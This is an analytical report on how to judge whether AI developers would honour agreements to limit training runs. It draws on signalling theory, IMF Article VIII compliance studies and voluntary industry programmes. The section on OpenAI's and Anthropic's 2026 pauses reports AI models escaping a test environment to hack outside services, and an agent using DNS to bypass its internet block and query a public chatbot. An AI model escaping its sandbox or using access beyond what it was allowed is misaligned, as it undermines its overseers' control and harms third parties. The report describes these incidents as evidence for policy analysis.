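Suppose that 50 of 100 firms would comply with an agreement if they joined and 50 would not. If 90% of the compliers and 60% of the others join, there will be 75 signatories, of which 45 will comply. Learning that a firm has joined should therefore raise belief in its compliance only from 50% to 60%. If just 10% of the others would join, learning the same thing should raise belief to 90%. The number of signatories can thus mislead, because the easier it is for insincere firms to sign, the longer the list and the weaker the evidence each signature provides.

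Refusals can be more informative. In the first case, 25 firms stay out and only 5 of them would have complied, so a refusal should lower the estimated chance that a firm would comply from 50% to 20%. This applies only if the firm had a fair chance to join. If a developer stayed out because its government would not countersign, its absence is evidence about the government rather than the developer.

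Whether 60% is enough depends on what the government relying on the promise could gain and lose. In Martin's model, a state should cooperate if the probability that its partner is reliable exceeds d/(b + d), where b is what it gains if the partner keeps its word and d is what it loses if the partner does not. If the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and a signature that raises the government's estimate from 50% to 60% shouldn't change its decision.

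### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In 2026, two leading developers held back some of their own training, although no agreement required it. As with joining an agreement, we can judge what this restraint reveals by asking how much more likely a cautious firm was than a racing firm to do the same in that position.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company stopped some training for two weeks and put a longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Smaller-scale training continued.

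Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security standards brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. It also describes new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not bill customers for this. The monitoring is an installment cost, incurred over time, and within a year or two it might well exceed the cost of the pause.

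The September pause was broader. On 20 September, during a training task, an agent that was not supposed to have live internet access used the domain name system to get around this and question a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but if 20 September, the date in OpenAI's own report, is right, the pause lasted eleven days at most.

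In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The claim is plausible, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted OpenAI's slower pace in August with a rival's. But OpenAI also uses the statement to argue for shared standards, so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which gives it a reason to stress how much pausing hurt its competitive position.

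More importantly, a racing firm would probably have paused too. A developer whose agents have escaped onto the internet has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and it can't trust results from a training environment that leaks. Semafor argues that safety is the product and that OpenAI would not last long selling unreliable systems. If 95% of cautious firms and 85% of racing firms would have paused in the same circumstances, the pause should raise a 50% prior that the firm is cautious only to 53%. Those percentages are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would raise the estimate much further.

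OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behavior. This deserves more weight because a firm that only wanted to close the leak could have done so and continued training. The amount of computation OpenAI discarded is not public, so we don't know how strong this evidence is.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

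According to The Next Web, Anthropic was saying in August that it did not need to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of a large training run. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that the company was not responding to a specific incident and wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

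He called the time "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also gave up staff time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

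The progress the company gave up is harder to estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, stopping completely for six weeks would mean losing about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks in 2025. But Anthropic continued small-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

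Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and he thinks the group's forecasting model somewhat underestimates the effect. His estimate doesn't measure the cost to Anthropic, which is what matters for judging the company's intentions. A delay could cost the company six weeks of sales from a better model even if it did almost nothing for public safety.

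Several other explanations fit the delay at least partly:

- **Security that any firm would want.** One stated purpose was to protect the model's weights, its learned parameters, from theft. They are among the company's most valuable assets, and Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- **Earlier incidents.** Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the decision. Yet Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recalls, and it had reason to avoid a repetition.
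- **Commercial timing.** Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days earlier after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. An announcement before the sale would have exposed the offer price to investors' reactions.
- **Ordinary slippage.** Outsiders cannot tell whether the run would really have been ready in November.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. But a single day's price cannot show what they thought of the delay, particularly as Amodei's essay contained other news. Mynavi News links falls in several software companies' shares to his remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

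The delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's September pause, because no new emergency forced it and a racing firm could more easily have gone ahead. But it is very small compared with what an agreement might require. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop Anthropic from training another frontier model, possibly for decades.

The essay's other commitment required a smaller sacrifice at first but may be more informative. Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after training it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the commitment and expects it to limit the loop in which each model immediately helps build the next. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks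 and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

This is an installment cost, which the company incurs again with every frontier model. Usefully, it rises as the models become better researchers, so a firm determined to win the race would find the waiting period increasingly hard to accept. But Anthropic adopted the waiting period as an experiment and could drop it just when keeping it becomes difficult. Outsiders would also struggle to see how staff were using an unreleased model. A contract to keep the rule for two years, with embedded evaluators checking compliance, would make the commitment much more convincing.

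### The dispute over pausing alone

Lifland thinks both of Anthropic's measures fall well short. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China". He then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he would have developers resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. He believes making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough by itself. AI Futures Project's earlier piece, *How to pace the US frontier*, had suggested that domestic regulation might usefully come before an international deal.

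A national pause would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than most sunk costs. The aggressive state that Patell and Guest describe gladly spends money to reassure its adversaries, because it expects to recover far more once it dominates them. A pause would use up the lead it needs to dominate them. But Beijing would have to be able to see that the pause was real, and a pause of a few weeks would use up too little of the lead to be strong evidence of peaceful intentions.

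When only one company pauses, its domestic competitors can keep the national lead, so Beijing learns much less about American intentions. But Beijing may not distinguish so sharply between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he wants legislation that slows development and a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing recruits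 and customers. This works best for the leading company, and he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. This copying doesn't require anyone to trust Anthropic's promises, so it might spread good practices even where signalling fails. It seems less suited to restraint on large runs, since a rival that doesn't copy a pause gains an advantage.

Mowshowitz points out that Amodei's first objection seems to assume a pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favor one that included every relevant party. If China is Amodei's main worry, Anthropic would sacrifice much less by complying with a treaty that also bound Chinese developers. If he mainly wants the benefits of AI soon, complying would require a large sacrifice whoever joined. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. Outsiders can't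 check a promise to stop that depends on the company's own beliefs.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to relying on lone pauses for a different reason. He argues in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge will take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". The developers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting but all would do better if none did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that survival requires developers to coordinate on slowing down.

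For this reason, a firm's refusal to pause alone is weak evidence that it would break an agreement. A firm loses the most by pausing when its competitors can keep going, and less when they must hold back too. A fairer test would be to offer each developer a commitment that takes effect only once its named rivals have signed. Firms could sign without the risk of being the only one to stop, so many insincere firms might sign too, but a firm that refused could no longer blame the competition.

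## Test whether joining changes behaviour

Suppose inspectors find that nine of an agreement's ten members keep to a compute cap, while only two of ten developers outside it stay below the same limit. If eight of the members would have stayed below the cap anyway, because they had no use for a larger run, the agreement changed the behaviour of one firm. It therefore accounts for 10 percentage points of the 70-point gap between members and non-members. The other 60 points are a selection effect, because the firms that joined were already more likely to comply.

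### Why high compliance proves little

By the early 1990s, several scholars of international regulation had observed that states mostly kept their treaties, although hardly anyone punished violations. They inferred that most breaches came from vague terms or weak administration, and that consultation and technical help would do more good than penalties.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with treaties, but doubt that this shows treaties change their behaviour. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise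 choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

The board member failed to measure difficulty. The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, Downs and colleagues imagine two states that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each state responds to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

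Their examples from arms control fit this pattern. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Neither agreement required much restraint, so good compliance was weak evidence that joining had changed behaviour. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more restraint and had more violations. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they made deep cuts with little enforcement. However, the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened without them.

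A cap on training runs could be as shallow as SALT II. If negotiators set it just above the largest run any developer was planning, every member would comply without changing its plans. C, the cost of compliance, would be close to zero, so even a tiny expected penalty would appear to work. The same penalty might fail under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits runs of a size that developers have already reached many times.

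### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate selection from the effect of joining concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts the article promises to let people buy foreign currency to pay ordinary bills from abroad, such as those for imports or interest. IMF members can accept it whenever they like, so researchers can compare governments that have accepted with those that haven't. Acceptance is permanent, and the IMF very rarely punishes a breach.

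The raw difference is large. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments restricted these payments in 26% of the years after signing and in 76% of the years when they had not signed.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, asked how much of that difference remains between countries in similar economic circumstances. She used logit regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. She held constant each country's growth, reserves, balance of payments, use of IMF loans, swings in export and import prices, and the time since it last imposed restrictions. A typical non-signatory had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical signatory. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared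 by the sixth year.

Simmons thinks the main reason is reputation. Investors expect a government that signs to keep payments open, so it loses more of their trust if it then imposes restrictions. Two of her other findings support this. Signatories were more likely to break the rule when their neighbours were doing so, which is when investors could infer least about them from a breach. And signatories that borrowed from the IMF complied less than those that didn't, so the IMF was probably not using its loans to enforce the article.

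But regression can control only for measured variables. A government that firmly believes in open markets may be more likely both to sign and to comply, and no data set records the strength of that belief. Von Stein (2005) tested this objection in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. She had good reason to suspect selection, because the IMF generally waits until a member has removed most of its restrictions before urging it to sign. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Once she controlled for economic conditions, governments within four years of signing behaved just like those that had already signed.

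To account for factors she couldn't measure, von Stein estimated three linked equations for whether a government signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. The method allows the unexplained parts of the decisions to sign and to restrict to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led governments to sign also made them less likely to restrict. After accounting for those factors, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after liberalisation and by almost nothing from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mostly works as a screen, because qualifying takes enough political effort to keep out governments that would not comply.

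Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a commitment harms a government, mainly governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the prospect of that harm will hold them to it when conditions change. They also suggested that governments may have liberalised early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the early liberalisation is partly an effect of the treaty.

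Simmons and Hopkins's statistical criticisms were more damaging. One variable in von Stein's equation for signing marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signing perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable. Von Stein had also changed several things at once, including how the analysis handled time. When they reran her model with the correlations set to zero, as if there were no hidden selection, the first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correlations restored. Hidden selection therefore explained about four points, and other modelling choices explained most of the gap between the two original studies.

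They then tried matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar non-signatory. They took 66 countries that signed, observed each from four years before signing to one year after, and looked for partners among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. A partner needed the same record of restrictions over the first four years and had to resemble the signatory on other measures, including openness to capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as signs of political will. They found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66.

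| Comparison | How it deals with selection | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | It doesn't | 50 points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| von Stein | Also models unmeasured causes of signing | 13 points in the first year after liberalisation, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches signatories with similar non-signatories | 18 points in the year of signing and 24 the year after |

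Matching did not settle the argument. The 95% confidence interval for the 24-point estimate runs from 4 to 43 points, and the interval for the year of signing includes zero. Matching also cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. The matched signatories had hardly liberalised before they signed; 70.5% had restrictions at the start of the period and 65.9% still had them the year before signing. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the countries that most worried von Stein, those that had already changed course, and the two sides were partly studying different governments.

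*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009), a later matching study, looked at governments whose preferences had visibly changed. It found that Article VIII still constrained governments after power had shifted from right to left, though less strongly. This is evidence against pure screening, since a treaty that only selected willing governments should stop predicting behaviour once an unwilling one takes over.

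Signing probably helped some governments through the first few years, when they were most tempted to go back, but nobody has shown how much it helped. Even the highest estimate in the table is little more than half the raw difference between members and non-members, so simply comparing the two groups greatly overstates the effect of signing.

### What a firm gains from membership

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, uses the economics of clubs to explain why companies join voluntary programmes. A club good is something that members can share without using it up and that outsiders can be denied, like an uncrowded private swimming pool. Potoski and Prakash argue that the club good of a voluntary programme is its brand. A factory that displays a respected certificate may find regulators more lenient and customers more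 loyal.

Members of a club share one brand, so each has a reason to cheat. A firm that displays the brand but skips the work saves money while the other members' good conduct maintains the brand's reputation. If enough firms do this, the brand becomes worthless and the honest firms have no reason to keep paying for it. A club can protect itself by having outsiders audit its members, publishing the results and expelling those that fail. It also has to decide how strict its standards should be, because stricter standards make the brand more valuable but put firms off joining.

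In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds adverse selection to the list of dangers. If nobody checks, the label is worth most to the firms with the worst records, so they may be the keenest to join. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that firms can also free ride, enjoying many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. She finds that codes have appeared only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe, which arguably now include frontier AI development.

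### Four programmes for firms

If club theory is right, joining should change behavior where somebody checks and attract shirkers where nobody does.

Responsible Care is the clearest example of a programme without checks. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes of practice, but for more than a decade no outsider verified that they had. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories report to the US government's Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its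 size and industry. Firms that polluted more for their sector were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The paper concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Selection here worked in the opposite direction from selection into Article VIII. The IMF's informal entry test favored governments that had already reformed, while a label that any association member could use appealed to firms that needed one. So an assessor can't assume that selection always makes an agreement look better than it is.

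Later work on Responsible Care found mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for firms' decisions to join. Members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants. The programme may have helped firms to do what was already in their interest, since an accident harms the firm's own plant and staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

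The industry association had meanwhile changed its rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a reply to the criticism from Terry Yosie, who ran the programme. He said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has used outside auditors from the start. It requires a factory to set goals, train its staff and correct its mistakes, but sets no limits on emissions. Auditors check the system and can withdraw the certificate, but need not publish their findings. Potoski and Prakash examined about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After modelling which facilities would seek certification, they found that certified facilities complied better with the law. This supports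 club theory, but regulators were already punishing violations, so the study is better evidence about a club backed by a regulator than about a club alone.

Under the Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and each utility largely chose its own measures. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) found no significant overall difference in emission cuts between participants and other utilities. But early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants did, while late joiners cooperated mostly in name and benefited from the credibility that the early ones had given the programme. The early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their states, so the programme may not have caused all of their cuts.

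Companies that join the UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The Compact removes members that don't publish an annual progress report, but it does not verify the reports' claims. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did better than non-members on superficial measures but worse on the costly ones that mattered most to human rights and the environment.

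| Programme | Who checked | What a shirker risked | How members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, until about 2002 | The members themselves | Very little | More pollution, but fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors, in private | Losing the certificate | Better compliance with the law |
| Climate Challenge | No independent auditor | Very little | No overall difference; early joiners did better and late joiners did not |
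| UN Global Compact | Nobody checks the content of reports | Removal for not reporting | Better on superficial measures, worse on costly ones |

The pattern is what club theory predicts, but four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of audits. ISO 14001 also differs from the others because it certifies single facilities rather than whole companies. Two broader comparisons are also consistent with the theory. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that the one with a credible threat of expulsion attracted cleaner firms, whereas the others risked attracting dirtier ones. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did not, on average, improve more than non-participants, and that self-monitored programmes did particularly badly.

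In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programmes use impartial evaluation and also rely on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, to discipline members. If he is right, a voluntary scheme for AI developers would be weakest when governments had made clear that they would not legislate, which is when people might want it as a substitute for law.

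### How far this carries to training runs

A statistician can detect a modest average effect across thousands of factories, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose four join an agreement and three stay out, and that three of the members but only one of the outsiders stay below the cap. If membership made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that favorable to members about 37% of the time. Regression and matching can't make up for such a small sample, so assessors will have to study each firm's decisions closely.

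The test should also measure the chance that every member complies, rather than the average effect of joining. If one chemical company in ten ignores a programme, the other nine can still make the air cleaner. But a single forbidden training run could produce the model that an agreement is meant to prevent. If five members each have a 90% chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is only 59%. Raising each firm's chance to 95% increases that to 77%. A five-point gain per firm would be a good result for most voluntary programmes, but here it would still leave almost a one-in-four chance of a breach. The decisions probably wouldn't be independent, since one firm's breach would give the others a reason to follow.

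Club theory fits AI developers in one respect. Outsiders tend to judge the industry as a whole, so a disaster at one company would damage the others, and each has some interest in policing its rivals. But firms stay in a club for the better reputation it gives them, which is part of B, and the theory's evidence comes from programmes in which compliance was fairly cheap. A frontier developer that held back a run might lose billions of dollars in revenue or fall behind its rivals, and it is doubtful that the reputation gained from any club is worth that much.

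Expulsion would be a weak threat for the same reason. A factory that loses its ISO 14001 certificate loses the benefit of its past efforts, whereas an expelled developer would be free to carry out large training runs. Expulsion would therefore have to deprive the developer of something else, such as access to new chips.

The IMF evidence is in some ways more relevant, because governments that signed Article VIII agreed to give up a tool they badly wanted in a crisis. Signing seems to have made the most difference in the first few years after a government stopped controlling payments. Something similar might happen with a developer that has just cancelled a large run and still has the chips and staff to restart it. But over time, a government loses the officials who ran the controls and its businesses adapt to open markets, so restoring the controls becomes harder. A developer's temptation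 to restart may instead grow as chips improve and rivals' models get better.

### Questions for an assessor

Statistics will be of little help, so the assessor has to reconstruct what each firm would have done without the agreement. These questions are a good place to start, and answering most of them requires documents from before the firm joined.

1. **What was the largest run the firm was planning before it joined?** Chip orders, electricity contracts and forecasts given to investors are better evidence than public statements. If nothing in them points to a run above the limit, compliance says almost nothing about the agreement.
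2. **When did the firm's plans change, and why?** A run cancelled two years before signing may mean that the firm expected the agreement, or that larger runs had stopped paying. Board papers from the time might distinguish the two, which the IMF data could not.
3. **What did the firm have to do to be admitted?** If only firms that were already complying could join, a good record afterwards is partly a result of the entry test.
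4. **Who declined to join, and what did they do next?** The most useful comparison is with a developer that wanted to join but couldn't, for example because its government refused to countersign. If it went on to carry out large runs while similar members did not, the agreement probably made a difference.
5. **Did the firm join early or late?** A late joiner may simply be borrowing the reputation that others have built. An early joiner may have been under political pressure that would have restrained it anyway.
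6. **Has compliance ever been expensive?** A year in which no rival pulled ahead is a poor test. The assessor should look for a moment when the firm had the chips and a commercial reason to break the cap, and find out who argued against doing so and whether they mentioned the agreement.
7. **Who produced the evidence of compliance?** Members of the Global Compact looked good on the measures that were easiest to improve. An assessor should give much more weight to a figure that an outsider has checked, and should ask which runs it leaves out.
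8. **What happened to the last member that broke the terms?** If other members knew about the breach and did nothing, the remaining firms have learned how little they would lose by doing the same.

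## Estimate the reputational cost of a breach for firms and for states

A firm that breaks a training-run agreement can lose money before any court acts, because staff may leave, customers may demand better terms, and governments may stop trusting what it says. These losses are the reputational part of L, the total loss that follows detection. Many scholars of international law think reputational losses are the main reason states keep their treaties. Economists have measured these losses for companies, and the results suggest they would do little to stop a firm from breaking a promise to hold back a training run.

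### How reputation is supposed to hold states to treaties

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that states care only about their own interests. Such a state still gains from a record of keeping its word, because other states will concede more in return for a promise they believe. If it breaks a treaty, it loses some of those future concessions.

How much reputation a state loses by breaching an agreement depends on what others expected. Iceland would earn no credit for honouring a treaty not to invade Lesotho, since it was never going to invade. A government that neglects an environmental treaty during a civil war loses little, because nobody expected its officials to work in a war zone. In Guzman's model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of compliance is no greater than some level X, and a state with a bad reputation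 to comply only up to a lower level, Y. They revise their view of a state only when it acts against these expectations.

Suppose outsiders expect a trusted AI developer to give up as much as $3 billion to keep its word, and a distrusted one as much as $1 billion. If holding back a run costs $500 million, they expect both to comply, and neither gains credit for it. At $2 billion, they expect only the trusted developer to comply, so it would lose reputation by breaching. At $5 billion, when the temptation to breach is greatest, they expect both to breach, so neither loses reputation by doing so.

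Guzman assumes that observers know what compliance costs. Outsiders don't know an AI firm's C, so a firm caught in a breach could exaggerate the pressure it was under, hoping they would conclude that any firm would have done the same. Morse and Pratt (2019), whose theory draws partly on research into corporate public relations, describe other defenses. Accused states deny the violation or call it an accident, then play down its seriousness or recommit to the rules. A developer could likewise blame its metering software for undercounting the operations, then sign a new pledge.

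In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of government debt and argued that governments repay foreign investors largely to protect their reputations. *Debt Default and History*, a review of the book, describes his three types of borrower. Stalwarts always pay, fair-weather borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and lemons default in bad times and sometimes in good ones. A developer that kept to a cap while it was ahead of its rivals might still be a fair-weather member, so it would have to comply while it was behind to show that it was a stalwart.

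This theory of debt has a well-known gap. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, point out that some governments can save money abroad whatever they have done in the past. Such a government benefits only temporarily from its bankers' trust, which isn't enough to make it repay. A forbidden model could similarly weaken a developer's reason to keep its word, if the model were so good that customers would buy it whether or not they trusted the developer. Kehoe and Cole respond that a country depends on trust in many other relationships, but that helps only if a breach in one damages the others.

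### Why a breach may damage only part of a reputation

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that most states have several reputations, which would help explain why states keep some treaties much more reliably than others. In their example, a teenager claims to be an expert programmer but fails to build a simple website. A neighbour who has just met him might decide he is untrustworthy and drop the idea of paying him to look after the house. A neighbour who has known him for years would conclude only that he overrates his programming, and would still let him look after the house.

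Downs and Jones (2002) argue that a breach of one agreement should reduce trust in another only if the costs of keeping both rise and fall for similar reasons and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A state gives up its least valuable agreements first, so breaking a minor one is weak evidence that it will break important ones.

By this test, a developer that broke a compute cap to catch up with a rival would lose credibility on other promises that the race makes harder to keep. These include a promise not to train on customers' data, which might improve its next model, but not a promise to pay its electricity bills. If the developer valued its largest contracts far more than its membership of the agreement, those customers could reasonably keep doing business with it as before.

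Downs and Jones make an exception for new states, because their partners have no long record to weigh a breach against. Some frontier developers may be in the same position. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so outsiders might draw broader conclusions from a breach by either company than from one by Google.

Guzman accepts that a state may have several reputations but argues that reputation still matters. A state with a good reputation in trade, for example, has a reason to keep its trade agreements. He thinks reputation can decide close cases without outweighing everything else. This is a sensible defence of the theory, but reputation may not be enough to enforce a compute cap, because the most important cases may not be close when a firm could gain billions by breaching.

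### The people who decide may not bear the loss

A state's reputation outlasts the government that decides whether to keep a treaty. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) argues that a government therefore considers only part of the damage a breach would do to that reputation. A government that expects to leave office in two years has little reason to worry about harm to the state a decade from now.

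A government's successor may also find the reputational damage from a breach easy to repair. Brewster gives the example of the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If foreign governments blamed the administration, a new president with different views could restore trust fairly quickly. If they blamed American voters, restoring trust would take a series of more moderate governments. If they blamed the freedom that the constitution gives a president in wartime, only constitutional change or a long record of better practice would help.

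A company's managers are in a similar position. If outsiders blame the chief executive for a forbidden run, the board can win back some trust by dismissing that person. A dismissal won't help if outsiders think competition would have led anyone in the job to do the same, but then the breach won't have surprised them much. Companies have one advantage over governments, because managers who own shares have a reason to care about damage that comes after they leave. The share price falls today if investors expect losses in ten years.

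Brewster also doubts that other states would carry out the usual threat to exclude a treaty-breaker from future agreements. She did not expect members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to shut out a state that missed its emissions target, because losing that state would harm the climate more than the missed target had. Expelling a developer that had broken a compute cap would likewise do more harm than the breach.

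Her last criticism is that scholars tend to credit reputation when a state keeps a treaty against its apparent interest, and a theory that explains every case this way can't be proven wrong. For companies, share prices allow a better test of whether reputation matters.

### What investors punish

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces only if buyers pay more than the product costs to make, so that the firm would lose future profits by cheating.

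Suppose a water filter costs $20 to make properly and $12 to make badly, and buyers need a year to discover the difference. If competition pushes the price down to $20, an honest maker earns nothing extra, while a cheat gains $8 a filter and has no future profit to lose. If buyers pay $21, the honest maker earns $1 on each filter for as long as they trust it. With a discount factor of 0.9 (a dollar due in a year is worth 90 cents today), $1 a year from next year onwards is worth $9. That is more than the $8 from cheating, so the maker keeps its promise. Advertising can make buyers more confident, because a firm that has spent heavily on its brand can't get the money back if buyers leave.

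Probably no one would pay an AI developer a similar premium for forgoing a forbidden training run, because customers pay more for a more capable model and the run might produce one.

Economists use event studies to measure what misconduct costs a firm. They estimate how much further the firm's share price fell around the news than the market's movement would predict, then subtract the legal penalties that investors could expect. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, lenders and suppliers will deal with the firm on worse terms.

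*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates the reputational cost to American companies that the authorities pursued for misreporting their accounts. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) does the same for companies that broke environmental law. The detailed environmental figures below come from a summary of that study, of the same title, by the asset manager Mirova.

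| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 585 firms, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000, with penalties known for 148 |
| Average fall in market value | 38% | 1.69% at the first report of an allegation |
| Legal penalties | 8.8% of the loss | On average 2.26% of the firm's value, against a share loss of 0.62% |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% of the loss | Statistically indistinguishable from zero |

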